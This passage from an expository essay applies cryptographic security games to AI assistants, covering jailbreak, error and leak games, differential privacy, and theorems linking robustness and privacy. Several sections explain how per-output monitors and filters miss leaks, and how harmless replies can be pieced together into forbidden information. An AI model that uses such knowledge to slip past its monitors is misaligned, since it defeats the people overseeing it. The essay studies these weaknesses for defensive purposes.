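Against the strongest attacker, a cipher can't provide secrecy without tamper resistance, because the attacker can use tampering to read messages. Suppose an attacker knows that a one-time pad hides either "PAY 100" or "PAY 200", flips the same bit as before and gets the altered ciphertext decrypted. If the result is "PAY 900", the original was 100. If it is "PAY :00", the original was 200, because flipping that bit turns the character 2 into a colon. The attacker's advantage rises from 0 to 1, although the cipher is unchanged. The swapped pair fails in the same way, since its decryption is the original message with every bit flipped. Bellare and colleagues prove that, in general,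 anyone who can turn the challenge into a related ciphertext can have that ciphertext decrypted and use the result to win the guessing game. Weaker attackers can make the same alteration but learn nothing from it, because they never see the decryption.

Whether secrecy and tamper resistance are one property in public-key encryption depends on what the attacker can do. They are separate properties if the attacker can only encrypt, but if the attacker can have almost any ciphertext decrypted, every scheme that has one also has the other.

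Results against a weak attacker may also fail to carry over to a stronger one. Non-malleability blocks the obvious use of access to decryption, which is to decrypt something related to the challenge, but it doesn't block every use. Bellare and colleagues show this with a scheme whose decryption program has a deliberate flaw. The public key includes a random string *u*. Anyone who submits *u* for decryption receives another random string, *v*, and anyone who submits *v* receives the secret key. An attacker without access to decryption has practically no chance of finding *v*, so the scheme stays non-malleable. But a lunchtime attacker can get the secret key with two queries and then read everything.

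The strongest attack assumes someone who can decrypt every message except the one they care about, which Bellare and colleagues admit looks artificial if taken literally. But real systems can give attackers something close to this ability. Dwork and Naor recount how Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a widely used encryption standard by submitting altered ciphertexts and noting which ones got the response "invalid". This let him decrypt any message he chose.

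### Two sound protections in the wrong order

A natural response is to use encryption for secrecy and an authentication code for tamper resistance. Bellare and Namprempre (2000), in *Authenticated Encryption*, analysed three ways of combining them. They assumed that the encryption hides messages from an attacker who can get messages of their choice encrypted, and that nobody can forge the code.

One way is to encrypt the message, compute the tag from the plaintext and send both. This can destroy secrecy, because an authentication code isn't required to hide the message. An unforgeable code would remain unforgeable even if every tag included a copy of the message. Even an ordinary code usually produces the same tag for the same message, so an eavesdropper could tell when the company repeated an order.

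Another is to compute the tag first, then encrypt the message and tag together. This hides the tag and prevents the bank from accepting an order that the company never wrote. But suppose the encryption adds one bit that decryption ignores. An attacker could flip that bit and, in the strongest attack, submit the result as a new ciphertext and get back the original message. The combination then fails the guessing game against that attacker, though it still hides messages from an eavesdropper.

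The remaining order is to encrypt first and compute the tag from the ciphertext. The bank checks the tag first and rejects altered ciphertexts without decrypting them. If the encryption and tagging schemes are secure and use separate keys, this order preserves both secrecy and tamper resistance.

Many engineers remembered this as a rule that encrypting first always works. Rogaway, Shrimpton and Namprempre call that summary incorrect in *Reconsidering Generic Composition*. The 2000 proof covers encryption that makes its own random choices, but common software libraries take a starting value from the caller, and that value is sent with the ciphertext. The international standard ISO/IEC 19772 relied on the proof for a design whose tag did not cover the starting value. In one common mode of encryption, flipping a bit of that value flips the same bit in the first block of the decrypted message.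 An attacker could therefore change 100 to 900 again, and the tag would still be valid because the ciphertext had not changed.

Rogaway and colleagues examined 160 possible constructions for the setting that engineers faced. They favoured eight, proved a ninth secure with a weaker guarantee, and could not settle three. They found counterexamples for all the others, so combining two sound parts was usually not enough to guarantee security.

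### How far the method carries over

In the 2025 lecture *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan reduces the cryptographer's approach to three questions about the adversary: what access they have, what their goals are and what measures their success. A threat model for an AI system answers much the same questions, so this part of the approach is easy to apply to AI. Cryptographers also use separations, which are examples showing that a system can have one property without another, and these apply to AI too. The assistant that read every misspelling correctly but gave any stranger a patient's file was an informal separation between error resistance and data-leakage resistance.

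But Vaikuntanathan warns of "Different models, Different goals, Different adversaries." He describes cryptography as putting theory first, assuming an adversary and aiming for the maximum, and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. He lists adversarial control and staying good when the inputs shift as separate challenges for AI. Nobody chose the father's misspelling to defeat the assistant, so a game based on the worst possible input may be the wrong test of error resistance. A model could fail it because of a few strange misspellings that no parent would type.

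Cryptographic proofs also rest on explicit assumptions, such as the difficulty of telling squares from non-squares. Defences for language models seldom have such assumptions. The short essay *A perspective on AI safety* suggests using stable experimental findings about large models as assumptions and deriving defences from them. If an attack then succeeded, researchers could ask whether the defence was badly designed or the assumption about the model was false.

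Jailbreaks pose a more basic difficulty because they are hard to define. After describing a series of attacks on aligned models, Vaikuntanathan remarks that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment!" The referee in the guessing game only has to compare the attacker's guess with a coin toss. Researchers can write jailbreaks, errors and leaks as games too, but a referee for jailbreaks has to decide whether an answer breaks the rules. Judges can disagree widely about that, as they did over Nguyen and colleagues' translated requests. A proof that jailbreak resistance does or does not imply another property would hold only for the judge written into the definition.

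## Jailbreaks, errors and leaks written as games

Jailbreaks, errors and leaks can each be written as a game like the guessing game for encryption. In the formulas below, *M* is the hospital's assistant, *x* is a message and *M*(*x*) is the reply, which may differ between runs. "Pr" means probability.

### Three games

The error game has no attacker. The hospital chooses a test distribution *D*, such as a large collection of real misspelled or incomplete questions, and a referee picks questions from it at random:

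error rate = Pr[*M*(*x*) is wrong], where *x* is a random question from *D*.

The assistant passes if the rate stays below some limit, say 1%.

In the jailbreak game, an attacker chooses *x*. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, give each message a set *T*(*x*) of forbidden replies. The attacker scores 1 if the reply is in the set and 0 if it isn't:

jailbreak rate = the highest Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *T*(*x*)] that any efficient attacker can reach by choosing *x*.

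By their definition, a model is secure only if no message can ever produce a forbidden reply.

A flaw that has almost no effect on the result of the error game can make the assistant lose the jailbreak game. Suppose there are a million equally likely messages and the assistant mishandles exactly one. If it responds to that message with a wrong dose, its error rate is one in a million, but if it responds with forbidden advice, an attacker who knows the message wins every time.

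For leaks, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy games in machine learning, set out the membership inference game:

1. A referee takes *n* random records from a population as the training set *S*, and trains a model on them.
2. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee picks a record *z* from *S*. On tails, *z* is a fresh record from the population.
3. The attacker receives the model and *z*, and guesses whether *z* came from *S*.

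The attacker's advantage has the same formula as in the guessing game for encryption.

Small changes to these rules can change the result. For example, some researchers take the fresh record only from outside *S*. Suppose half the population's records are identical blank forms. A large training set almost certainly contains the blank form, so under this rule a blank *z* must be a member. An attacker who guesses "member" for blank forms and "not a member" for everything else is right about 75% of the time without looking at the model.

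Choosing *z* at random also measures only the average risk, and a patient with a rare disease may face a much higher one. In the strictest version, the attacker chooses every training example but one and names two candidates for the last, and a coin flip determines which of them the referee uses. The same design can test secrets outside the training data. For example, the coin flip could determine which of two records is in the hospital's document store, or which of two system prompts the assistant has.

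### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single training record can change what an algorithm outputs. For a training algorithm *A*, it requires that

Pr[*A*(*S*) is in *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*S*′) is in *E*] + δ.

Here *S* and *S*′ are any two training sets that differ in one record. *E* is any set of models that training might produce, so the inequality covers every feature an attacker could look for. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much likelier an outcome can become when one record changes, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Since *e* is about 2.718, no outcome can become more than about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1 and δ = 0. According to NIST's slides on the subject, a smaller ε means more noise, more privacy and less accuracy.

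The inequality also limits how well an attacker can do in the strictest game. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates it using the attacker's two error rates. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm, which is guessing *S* when the truth is *S*′, and let *m* be the chance of the opposite mistake. Then differential privacy requires

*f* + *e*^ε × *m* ≥ 1 − δ and *e*^ε × *f* + *m* ≥ 1 − δ.

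Adding the two gives (1 + *e*^ε)(*f* + *m*) ≥ 2(1 − δ). The attacker's advantage is 1 − *f* − *m*, so

advantage ≤ (*e*^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (*e*^ε + 1).

Salem and colleagues cite this as the tightest known bound. If δ = 0, an attacker can be right at most 52.5% of the time when ε = 0.1, 73% when ε = 1 and 99.3% when ε = 5. Readers therefore learn little about how much privacy anyone has if a developer reports using differential privacy without giving ε.

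*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which applies the inequality to users' messages instead of training records, gives two further rules. Processing an output afterwards cannot weaken the guarantee. Releasing more outputs does, because *t* outputs with parameter ε have a joint parameter of *t* × ε. Ten outputs at ε = 0.1 raise the attacker's limit from 52.5% to 73%.

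Leakage resistance is also several properties. Salem and colleagues compare five privacy games and determine, for every ordered pair, whether resistance in the first implies resistance in the second. A model that resists attackers in the strictest game also resists membership inference and record reconstruction, but it may still reveal facts about the training data as a whole, such as what share of a clinic's patients have hepatitis. Differential privacy protects each patient's record, but a clinic that wants to keep that share secret needs another protection.

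### Four toy systems

Four invented assistants separate the three games from one another.

The *refuser* is an assistant that replies "Please call the ward" to every message. Its replies don't depend on any record, so an attacker in the leak game can only guess.

The *reciter* answers medical questions correctly and declines requests for harmful advice. But if someone types the first line of a record from its training data, it prints the rest. An attacker in the membership game types the first line of *z*, checks whether the rest appears, and correctly guesses almost every time whether *z* was in the training data.

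The *pushover* was trained on published medical textbooks and has never had access to a patient's record. It answers every question correctly, even harmful ones such as how to sedate a relative without her noticing.

The *bungler* has never had access to a patient's record either, and it declines harmful requests. It answers all other questions by picking at random from plausible answers.

| System | Error game | Jailbreak game | Leak game |
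|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reciter | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Pushover | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Bungler | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Each of the three properties is missing from some system that has the other two, so no two of them imply the third. The bungler has the same results as the refuser, but it does answer questions, so nobody can dismiss it as a system that does nothing. One system can also have all three properties. A search box with good spelling correction and a published table of doses would pass all three games on dosage questions, though this would be much harder for a general-purpose assistant.

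These results depend on what the hospital forbids. The reciter passes the jailbreak game only because *T*(*x*) leaves out patients' records. If the hospital adds them, the same flaw makes the reciter fail both the jailbreak game and the leak game. If *T*(*x*) also included every wrong answer, a perfect score in the jailbreak game would guarantee a perfect score in the error game. Redefining *T*(*x*) can therefore make the properties overlap without telling us anything about the systems.

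Choosing *z* at random can also hide a leak. If the reciter printed only one of 10,000 records, the referee would rarely pick that one, so the attacker's advantage would be about 0.0001, even though that patient would have lost all her privacy. An attacker who could choose her record for the test would detect the leak at once.

The toy systems are contrived, like the doubled ciphertext that Bellare and colleagues used for encryption. They prove only that the properties are logically independent, not that they vary separately in the models companies train.

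### Judging one run or comparing several

Suppose the developers stop the reciter from printing records, but it now ends every reply with "Kind regards" if Mrs Lee's record was in its training data and "Best wishes" if it was not. No sensible rule book would forbid either phrase, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can find out whether Mrs Lee was a patient.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why leaks like this are hard to catch. A *trace* is the record of a single run of a system. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. One of their examples is a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, which is in effect a list of acceptable systems, each described by everything it might do.

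Secrecy is usually a hyperproperty. The classic version, *noninterference*, requires that the actions of high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users see. Checking this means comparing a run with what would have happened if the high-clearance users had acted differently.

Removing some of a system's possible behaviours can break secrecy, although it can never break a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing determining which. This system satisfies the policy that the *possible* outputs don't depend on the secret, since 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. If the system is restricted so that it always outputs the secret bit, it breaks the policy, even though every one of its runs was also a possible run of the original. When the secret and the output are both 1, inspecting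 that run can't reveal which system produced it.

Jailbreak resistance, as Glukhov and colleagues define it for a single reply, is a trace property. A referee can judge each exchange alone, and the assistant passes if none is forbidden. Leakage resistance generally requires comparing runs with different secrets. The inequality in differential privacy makes this comparison explicit, with *S* on one side and *S*′ on the other. Error resistance is a mixed case because a referee can judge each answer alone, but a limit on the error *rate* applies to all the runs together, like Clarkson and Schneider's example of a limit on mean response time.

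This matters for the filters developers put around language models, because most check one output or action at a time. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) use the example of an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it offers. Two calendars could have the same free slots. In one, a busy period is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In the other, it is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers Thursday. Each message is harmless on its own, but the assistant's choice of day depends on the interview.

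Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any leak of this kind. Any single run is consistent with the policy because there is no other run for it to conflict with, so flagging it would be a false alarm. They extend the result to systems that behave randomly, because any single observation could have come from a safe assistant or a leaky one. Comparing many runs helps, but it gives only statistical evidence.

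They also tried this on nine language models acting as monitors. The models almost always approved the leaky behaviour when shown one action at a time, but flagged it when shown both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails the group surveyed compares runs.

A filter on single outputs can still catch some leaks. If it has a list of the hospital's records, it can block any reply that contains one, which would have stopped the reciter. It could also catch the calendar leak by blocking every message the assistant sends after reading a private entry, but this would block many harmless messages too.

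### Following the data

An alternative is *taint tracking*, which follows where data goes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. *SPA* (2026) explains that a system called FIDES labels an agent's working context by combining the labels of everything the agent has read. Software then blocks actions that the combined label does not permit. This resembles the less strict of MITRE's integrity policies from the 1970s.

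Tracking checks a single run instead of comparing runs, and requires that nothing with a secret label reach a public output. The rule is stricter than secrecy requires. If an assistant has read Mrs Lee's record and then says when the canteen closes, the reply carries a secret label although it reveals nothing about her. This strictness may be tolerable, since *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) found that FIDES could do a wide range of tasks securely with "a modest loss in utility".

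Pandey and colleagues point out that tracking only copied data misses the calendar leak, because the assistant sends nothing but free slots that it is allowed to share. Tracking that also follows every decision private data might have influenced rejects nearly every disclosure the assistant makes after reading such data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) aims for a full guarantee, within a programming language built for the purpose, that only inputs at or below a result's label can have influenced the result. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could infer from a program that never finishes.

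A hospital would not want complete noninterference, since a ward doctor's screen should change when the patient's record does. *AgentSecBench* (2026) therefore combines the noninterference test with a list of permitted flows, which someone still has to write correctly.

### One game for everything

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single game that covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. The paper describes an AI system as two algorithms. One learns a model from data, and the other produces a result from the model, a prompt and a context, which includes the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool output.

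A yes-or-no test called φ (phi) checks each result along with its prompt and context, and accepts only results that are correct, useful and harmless. It would reject the father's wrong dose as incorrect, the refuser's reply as useless, and a stranger's copy of a patient's record as harmful. Villa and colleagues don't expect anyone to program φ. They use it to define success, as the guessing game for encryption uses a coin toss.

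They define normal performance as *completeness*. A system is *p*-complete if, for every efficient algorithm that picks a prompt and context, φ accepts the system's result with probability at least *p*. The algorithm can use the same data sources as the training process but cannot see the finished model.

The security game then gives an attacker some or all of four powers: seeing the model, altering the training data, choosing the context, and trying prompts on the model before the final attempt. The attacker always chooses the final prompt and wins if φ rejects the result. A separate test rules out trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The attacker's advantage is

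advantage = Pr[φ rejects the result] − (1 − *p*).

If a system is 0.95-complete and an attacker gets a bad result 15% of the time, the attacker's advantage is 0.10, because the baseline already includes a 5% failure rate.

Completeness is much stricter than average accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 99% of realistic questions correctly but always fails on one strange spelling of a drug's name. Its completeness is 0, because some algorithm sends that spelling every time. Villa and colleagues note that the completeness game is the security game restricted to one power, choosing the context.

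Oddly, this means that an attacker who hasn't seen the model or tried any prompts on it can, by definition, have no advantage, because completeness already covers every prompt that an efficient algorithm could pick. If Monday's user copied the crime-novel trick from a website without doing either, the framework counts the trick as a shortfall in ordinary performance. The framework unifies error resistance and jailbreak resistance partly by judging both on the worst case, which removes the feature that distinguished them.

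### Splitting the test in two

Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about dividing the work between two modules. Suppose φ consists of two requirements, φ₁ and φ₂, and a result must meet both. A "creative" module drafts a result that should meet φ₂, and a "boring" module checks whether the draft meets φ₁. The user receives the draft if the boring module accepts it and an empty reply otherwise.

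If the modules are *p*₁-complete and *p*₂-complete, the theorem states that the combination is *p*-complete with

*p* ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

A combination of modules can fail only if at least one module fails, so its chance of failure is at most the sum of theirs. Two modules that succeed 98% and 97% of the time give a combination that succeeds at least 95% of the time. With 60% and 50%, the guaranteed success rate is only 10%. The security proof similarly shows that an attacker's chance of success against the combination is at most the sum of the chances against the modules.

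The bound appears to hold only if φ accepts an empty reply when the boring module rightly rejects a draft. Suppose a nurse asks a routine question and the draft answers it well but names another patient. The boring module rightly rejects the draft, so the nurse gets no answer, although neither module has failed at its own task. Since φ must accept that empty reply for the bound to hold, the bound gives no protection against over-refusal.

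A good enough boring module may also be hard to build. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

The single game is useful because a designer who uses it must state the attacker's powers and count every kind of failure, but the three properties remain separate. All four toy systems fail the game, each on a different part of φ or for a different reason, and the theorem assigns those parts to different modules. Someone who knew only that a system had failed could not tell whether to retrain it, teach it to refuse or remove records from its training data.

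### Leaks spread over many answers

Villa and colleagues go further and argue that every confidentiality problem reduces to ensuring that φ accepts the prompt, context and result. That works for the stranger who receives a patient's record, because the failure is visible in a single exchange, but not for Mrs Lee and the two sign-offs. Whether "Kind regards" reveals anything depends on what the assistant would have written without her record, which isn't part of φ's input. Forbidding the phrase would also wrongly fail assistants that use it for everyone. For training data, Villa and colleagues themselves use the strictest membership game, which compares two possible training sets, and they prove that security in that game conflicts with learning.

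Leaks can also build up over several exchanges. Suppose a stranger offers to drive Mrs Lee to hospital and asks where to take her on Tuesday. The assistant says Room 4. In a new conversation, the stranger asks which clinic uses Room 4 on Tuesdays, and the assistant says the cancer clinic. A receptionist might give either answer without hesitation, but together they reveal that Mrs Lee is going to the cancer clinic.

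Glukhov and colleagues define an attacker of this kind, whom they call *inferential*. Their concern is dangerous knowledge, but the definition fits patients' data equally well. The attacker asks *k* questions and never needs a forbidden reply. Success depends on how much more strongly the attacker believes the protected answer afterwards. For a single protected answer,

leakage = (belief after) × log(belief after / belief before).

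If the stranger's belief that Mrs Lee has cancer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only about 0.02, because the stranger still thinks cancer is very unlikely.

One could try to rescue φ by putting the whole conversation into the context, so that it could reject the reply that completes the picture. But the stranger can open a new conversation or use another account, and Glukhov and colleagues assume that a defence may have no access to earlier exchanges. They instead limit what each reply can leak. If each leaks at most ε on average, *k* replies leak at most *k* × ε, plus a term for any dependence between the replies. (This ε is a limit on their leakage measure, not the one in differential privacy, though it adds up in a similar way.)

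Their example of such a defence randomly replaces some replies with empty ones. Suppose the most revealing question would leak 0.5 and the hospital wants to keep the total below 0.1 over 20 questions. If we ignore dependence, each reply can leak at most 0.005, so the assistant can answer only one question in a hundred. If empty replies are worthless to honest users, the assistant's usefulness falls by 99% wherever the hospital applies the defence.

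Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Organizations once removed names from datasets and assumed that nobody could identify the people in them, but combinations of the remaining details often identified them. Filtering replies one at a time rests on a similar assumption, that replies which are harmless separately are also harmless together. The comparison also shows that misuse doesn't always fit the jailbreak game, because a user can get the dangerous instructions a jailbreaker wants by piecing together harmless replies, as someone extracting a secret would.

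### Who decides what is harmful

The jailbreak game needs someone to say which replies belong in *T*(*x*). In a 2025 position paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, complain that researchers have no formal definition of a harmful reply. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, make the same complaint and contrast language models with image classifiers, for which researchers can write

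robustness at *x* = max *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) over all *x*′ in *C*(*x*).

Here *f* is the classifier, *C*(*x*) contains the permitted alterations of a picture *x*, and *d* measures how much the output changes, for example 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. A smaller maximum means a more robust classifier. The referee only has to compare two labels. With a language model, almost any text is a permitted attack, and no standard distance measures whether one reply is more harmful than another. Human raters disagree about harm, and Schwinn and colleagues report that the models researchers use as judges are often only slightly better than guessing.

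A poor judge adds noise and can also make a system look safer than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could use the benchmark's judge as a filter and block every reply it flags. The system would then get a perfect score, even if the judge missed some harmful replies. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful text they supplied, the output is harmful but gives the user nothing new.

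Models also have different rules. Schwinn and colleagues mention benchmarks that count copying protected text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Two models that resist pressure equally well can therefore get different jailbreak rates when their developers set different rules.

The other games have problems too. The error game requires correct answers. A pharmacy has them for doses, but nobody has them for many requests for advice. The membership game requires distinct records, and Rando and colleagues note that the training data of large language models may cover much of the internet, with no clear boundaries between items. If a patient's story appears in three news articles and a forum post, it is unclear what removing "her record" would mean.

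Rando and colleagues also report a more optimistic view, that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial examples because a developer only has to prevent a behaviour in every context, while an image classifier must still be able to give every label when it is correct. This difference would help most with narrow rules that leave little to interpret. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing particular kinds of harm separately instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in one score.

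Disagreement about what counts as harmful hardly affects the results for the four toy systems, since any sensible judge would pass the refuser and fail the pushover. It matters much more when comparing two ordinary models with jailbreak rates of 4% and 6%, because a different judge could reverse their ranking.

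## Theorems that join the properties or set them against each other

The four toy assistants show that the three properties are logically independent in general, but a theorem can still connect two properties for a specific task, data and attacker. The closest connection proved so far is between privacy and robustness to falsified records, a kind of robustness that the hospital example did not include.

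### From falsified records to private answers

Suppose the hospital wants to publish its patients' typical waiting time. An estimator is a rule that computes an answer from the records. Statisticians call it robust if its answer stays close to the truth even when someone who has seen all the records replaces a fraction of them with anything they like. Differential privacy requires that changing any one record barely changes the probability of each answer. Both properties limit how much changed records can affect the answer, a resemblance that Dwork and Lei pointed out in 2009.

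A robust estimator is not automatically private. The median, the middle value when the records are in order, is robust because one false record, such as a waiting time of a million minutes, shifts it by at most one place. But an attacker who knows every record except one can tell which of two candidate values the last record holds by computing the median for each and comparing the results with the published median. This always works if the two medians differ.

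Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, turn robust estimators into differentially private ones without needing to know how they work inside. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, found the same method independently. It has two steps:

1. Give each candidate answer a score, the smallest number of records that would have to change before the robust estimator gave that answer, or one very close to it.
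2. Pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to *e*^(−ε × score / 2).

(Hopkins and colleagues leave out the 2 and call the resulting privacy parameter 2ε, which comes to the same thing.)

If 101 patients waited 50, 51, 52 and so on up to 150 minutes, the median wait is 100 minutes. For the median to reach 110, ten patients who waited less than 110 minutes would need new records showing longer waits. In this example, the hospital allows whole-minute answers from 0 to 200 and chooses ε = 1.

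| Answer in minutes | Records that must change | Weight compared with the true median | Chance that the hospital publishes it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 24% |
| 105 | 5 | *e*^−2.5 ≈ 0.08 | 2% |
| 110 | 10 | *e*^−5 ≈ 0.007 | 0.2% |
| 120 | 20 | *e*^−10 ≈ 0.00005 | 0.001% |
| 200 | 51 | *e*^−25.5 | practically 0 |

The published figure is within 5 minutes of the true median about 94% of the time.

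It is private because changing one patient's record changes each score by at most 1, and therefore each weight by a factor of at most *e*^0.5. The total weight also changes by at most that factor. Each answer's probability is its weight divided by the total, so no answer becomes more than *e* times as likely, which is what differential privacy requires when ε = 1.

The answers are accurate because the estimator is robust. An answer scores low if changing a few records would make the estimator give it, and a robust estimator stays near the truth under such changes. The ordinary average would do much worse because, if a record could contain any number, changing one could move the average anywhere. No answer would then score above 1, so a wildly wrong answer would be 61% as likely as the right one.

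The method becomes expensive when the answer consists of many numbers. Each wrong answer is unlikely, but the number of wrong answers grows exponentially with the length of the list, and together they can outweigh the good ones. In Asi and colleagues' version, the robust estimator must withstand

2 × (*d* × ln(*R*/*a* + 1) + ln(1/β)) / ε

changed records. Here *d* is how many numbers the answer contains, *R* is the size of the range they may lie in, *a* is the precision wanted and β is the acceptable chance of failure. If *R*/*a* is 100, β is 5% and ε is 1, this comes to about 15 records for one number and about 9,200 for a list of 1,000.

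Computing the scores is also an obstacle because it can require searching through every way of altering the records. Hopkins and colleagues found fast methods for some important cases, such as estimating the mean of many measurements that follow bell curves. They also give an example in which their general analysis greatly overestimates how many records a private method needs. They call the broader relationship between robustness and privacy subtle.

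### From private answers back to robustness

The converse has a much shorter proof. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, start with an algorithm that is differentially private, with δ = 0, and gives a bad answer with probability β. Changing one record multiplies the probability of a bad answer by at most *e*^ε. After someone falsifies *m* records, it is therefore at most

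β × *e*^(*m* × ε).

Suppose ε = 1 and the algorithm fails one time in a million. With ten false records, it fails at most 2.2% of the time. With fourteen, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Robust statistics usually requires much more, such as withstanding false entries in 1% of the records. If the hospital has 10,000 records, that means 100 false ones, and the algorithm's original chance of failure must be well below *e*^−100, which is less than one in 10^43. Programmers normally make a randomized algorithm more reliable by running it several times and combining the results, but here each run weakens the privacy guarantee. Georgiev and Hopkins report that the best private methods for many statistical problems still reach such tiny failure rates. But many of those methods are too slow to use, and Hopkins and colleagues observe that most fast private methods do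 not reach these rates. If δ is not 0, it must also be exponentially small, far below its usual values.

The link also means that when robustness requires more records, privacy can too. A common statistical task is checking whether *d* measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, are uncorrelated. Without privacy or false records, the number of records needed grows in proportion to *d*. Other researchers had proved that a method robust to a constant fraction of false records needs a number proportional to *d*², and Georgiev and Hopkins deduce that a private method with a very low failure rate does too. For 100 measurements, this raises the requirement from on the order of 100 records to on the order of 10,000.

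Asi and colleagues combined the two directions. They showed that, for tasks whose answer is a single number, the smallest error any private method can guarantee is within a constant factor of the smallest error any method can guarantee when an attacker falsifies roughly ln(*n*)/ε of the *n* records. This holds under mild conditions, if the two guarantees can have slightly different chances of failure. For 10,000 records and ε = 1, the attacker falsifies about 9 records. The result extends to answers made up of a few numbers.

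The theorem compares the best methods for a task, so it doesn't mean that every robust method is private. The exact median is robust but not private, and a program that publishes a random number is perfectly private but useless as an estimate. Asi and colleagues also explain that privacy is the stricter demand because it has to hold for every possible set of records, while a robust estimator only needs to work on typical ones. But robust estimators often tolerate a constant fraction of the records being falsified, while private ones usually tolerate only a few changes.

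These are the strongest results in favour of a single underlying property, but they have little bearing on the hospital's assistant. The attacker in them falsifies the records that the estimator learns from, whereas Monday's user, who got the sedation advice, and the father who misspelled the medicine only typed messages. The proofs don't limit how a finished model responds to an unusual or hostile prompt.

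The tasks are also far simpler than training a language model. If a model's billion weights were treated as a billion estimated numbers, Asi and colleagues' formula would require a training method that withstands more than nine billion falsified records. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so a better argument might require less robustness, but nobody has such an argument for language models. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, March 2026) still applied the reduction to estimating averages and fitting linear relationships. It gave evidence that even for these tasks, every fast private method must be less accurate than the best slow one.

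### Errors in noise and attacks nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses geometry to connect the errors that noise and adversarial examples cause in image classifiers, although only adversarial examples need an attacker. A small colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and the difference between two pictures is the ordinary distance between their points. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

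Suppose the classifier is linear, so that a flat boundary separates the pictures it gets right from those it gets wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a picture across. That part follows a single bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary must lie where 1% of the bell curve remains, which is 2.33 standard deviations out. The nearest error is therefore about 0.23 away from the clean picture. In general,

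distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

Noise at this level typically moves a picture by 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. Most of that movement is in directions that don't lead to an error, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does. Making the classifier more accurate in noise therefore helps little against attacks. If its error rate in noise fell from 1% to one in a million, the nearest error would still be only 0.48 away.

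For classifiers with curved boundaries, the guarantee is weaker. It covers only noisy versions of a picture, at least half of which have an error within the same distance, 0.23 in this example. It doesn't cover the clean picture, because a classifier could be right everywhere near it and make all its mistakes further out. Ford and colleagues found a classifier of handwritten digits that came close to this, since training had made it more resistant to small attacks but no better in noise. Most of the other networks they tested behaved much as the linear formula predicts.

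The bound also means that a classifier must resist noise to resist attacks, if one measures the attacks from noisy pictures. To keep the nearest error more than 0.5 away from most noisy pictures, a classifier must be wrong on fewer than about one in three million of them. Resisting noise does not guarantee resisting attacks, because a classifier can be wrong on very few noisy pictures and still have errors close to nearly all of them.

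The theorem covers noise, which is only one source of errors. It doesn't cover fog or altered contrast, and Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made classifiers worse on pictures with those changes. The theorem also has no direct counterpart for the misspelled medicine, because letters don't change gradually and parents' misspellings don't follow a bell curve.

### A task that forces a choice

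Ford and colleagues linked resistance to attacks with resistance to noise, but resistance to attacks can conflict with accuracy on clean inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

A hypothetical program sorts scans into diseased and healthy using one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones from each scan. The strong clue is either +1 or −1 and points to the right diagnosis 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +0.03 if the patient is ill and −0.03 if not. A single weak clue points the right way about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points the right way about 99.9% of the time.

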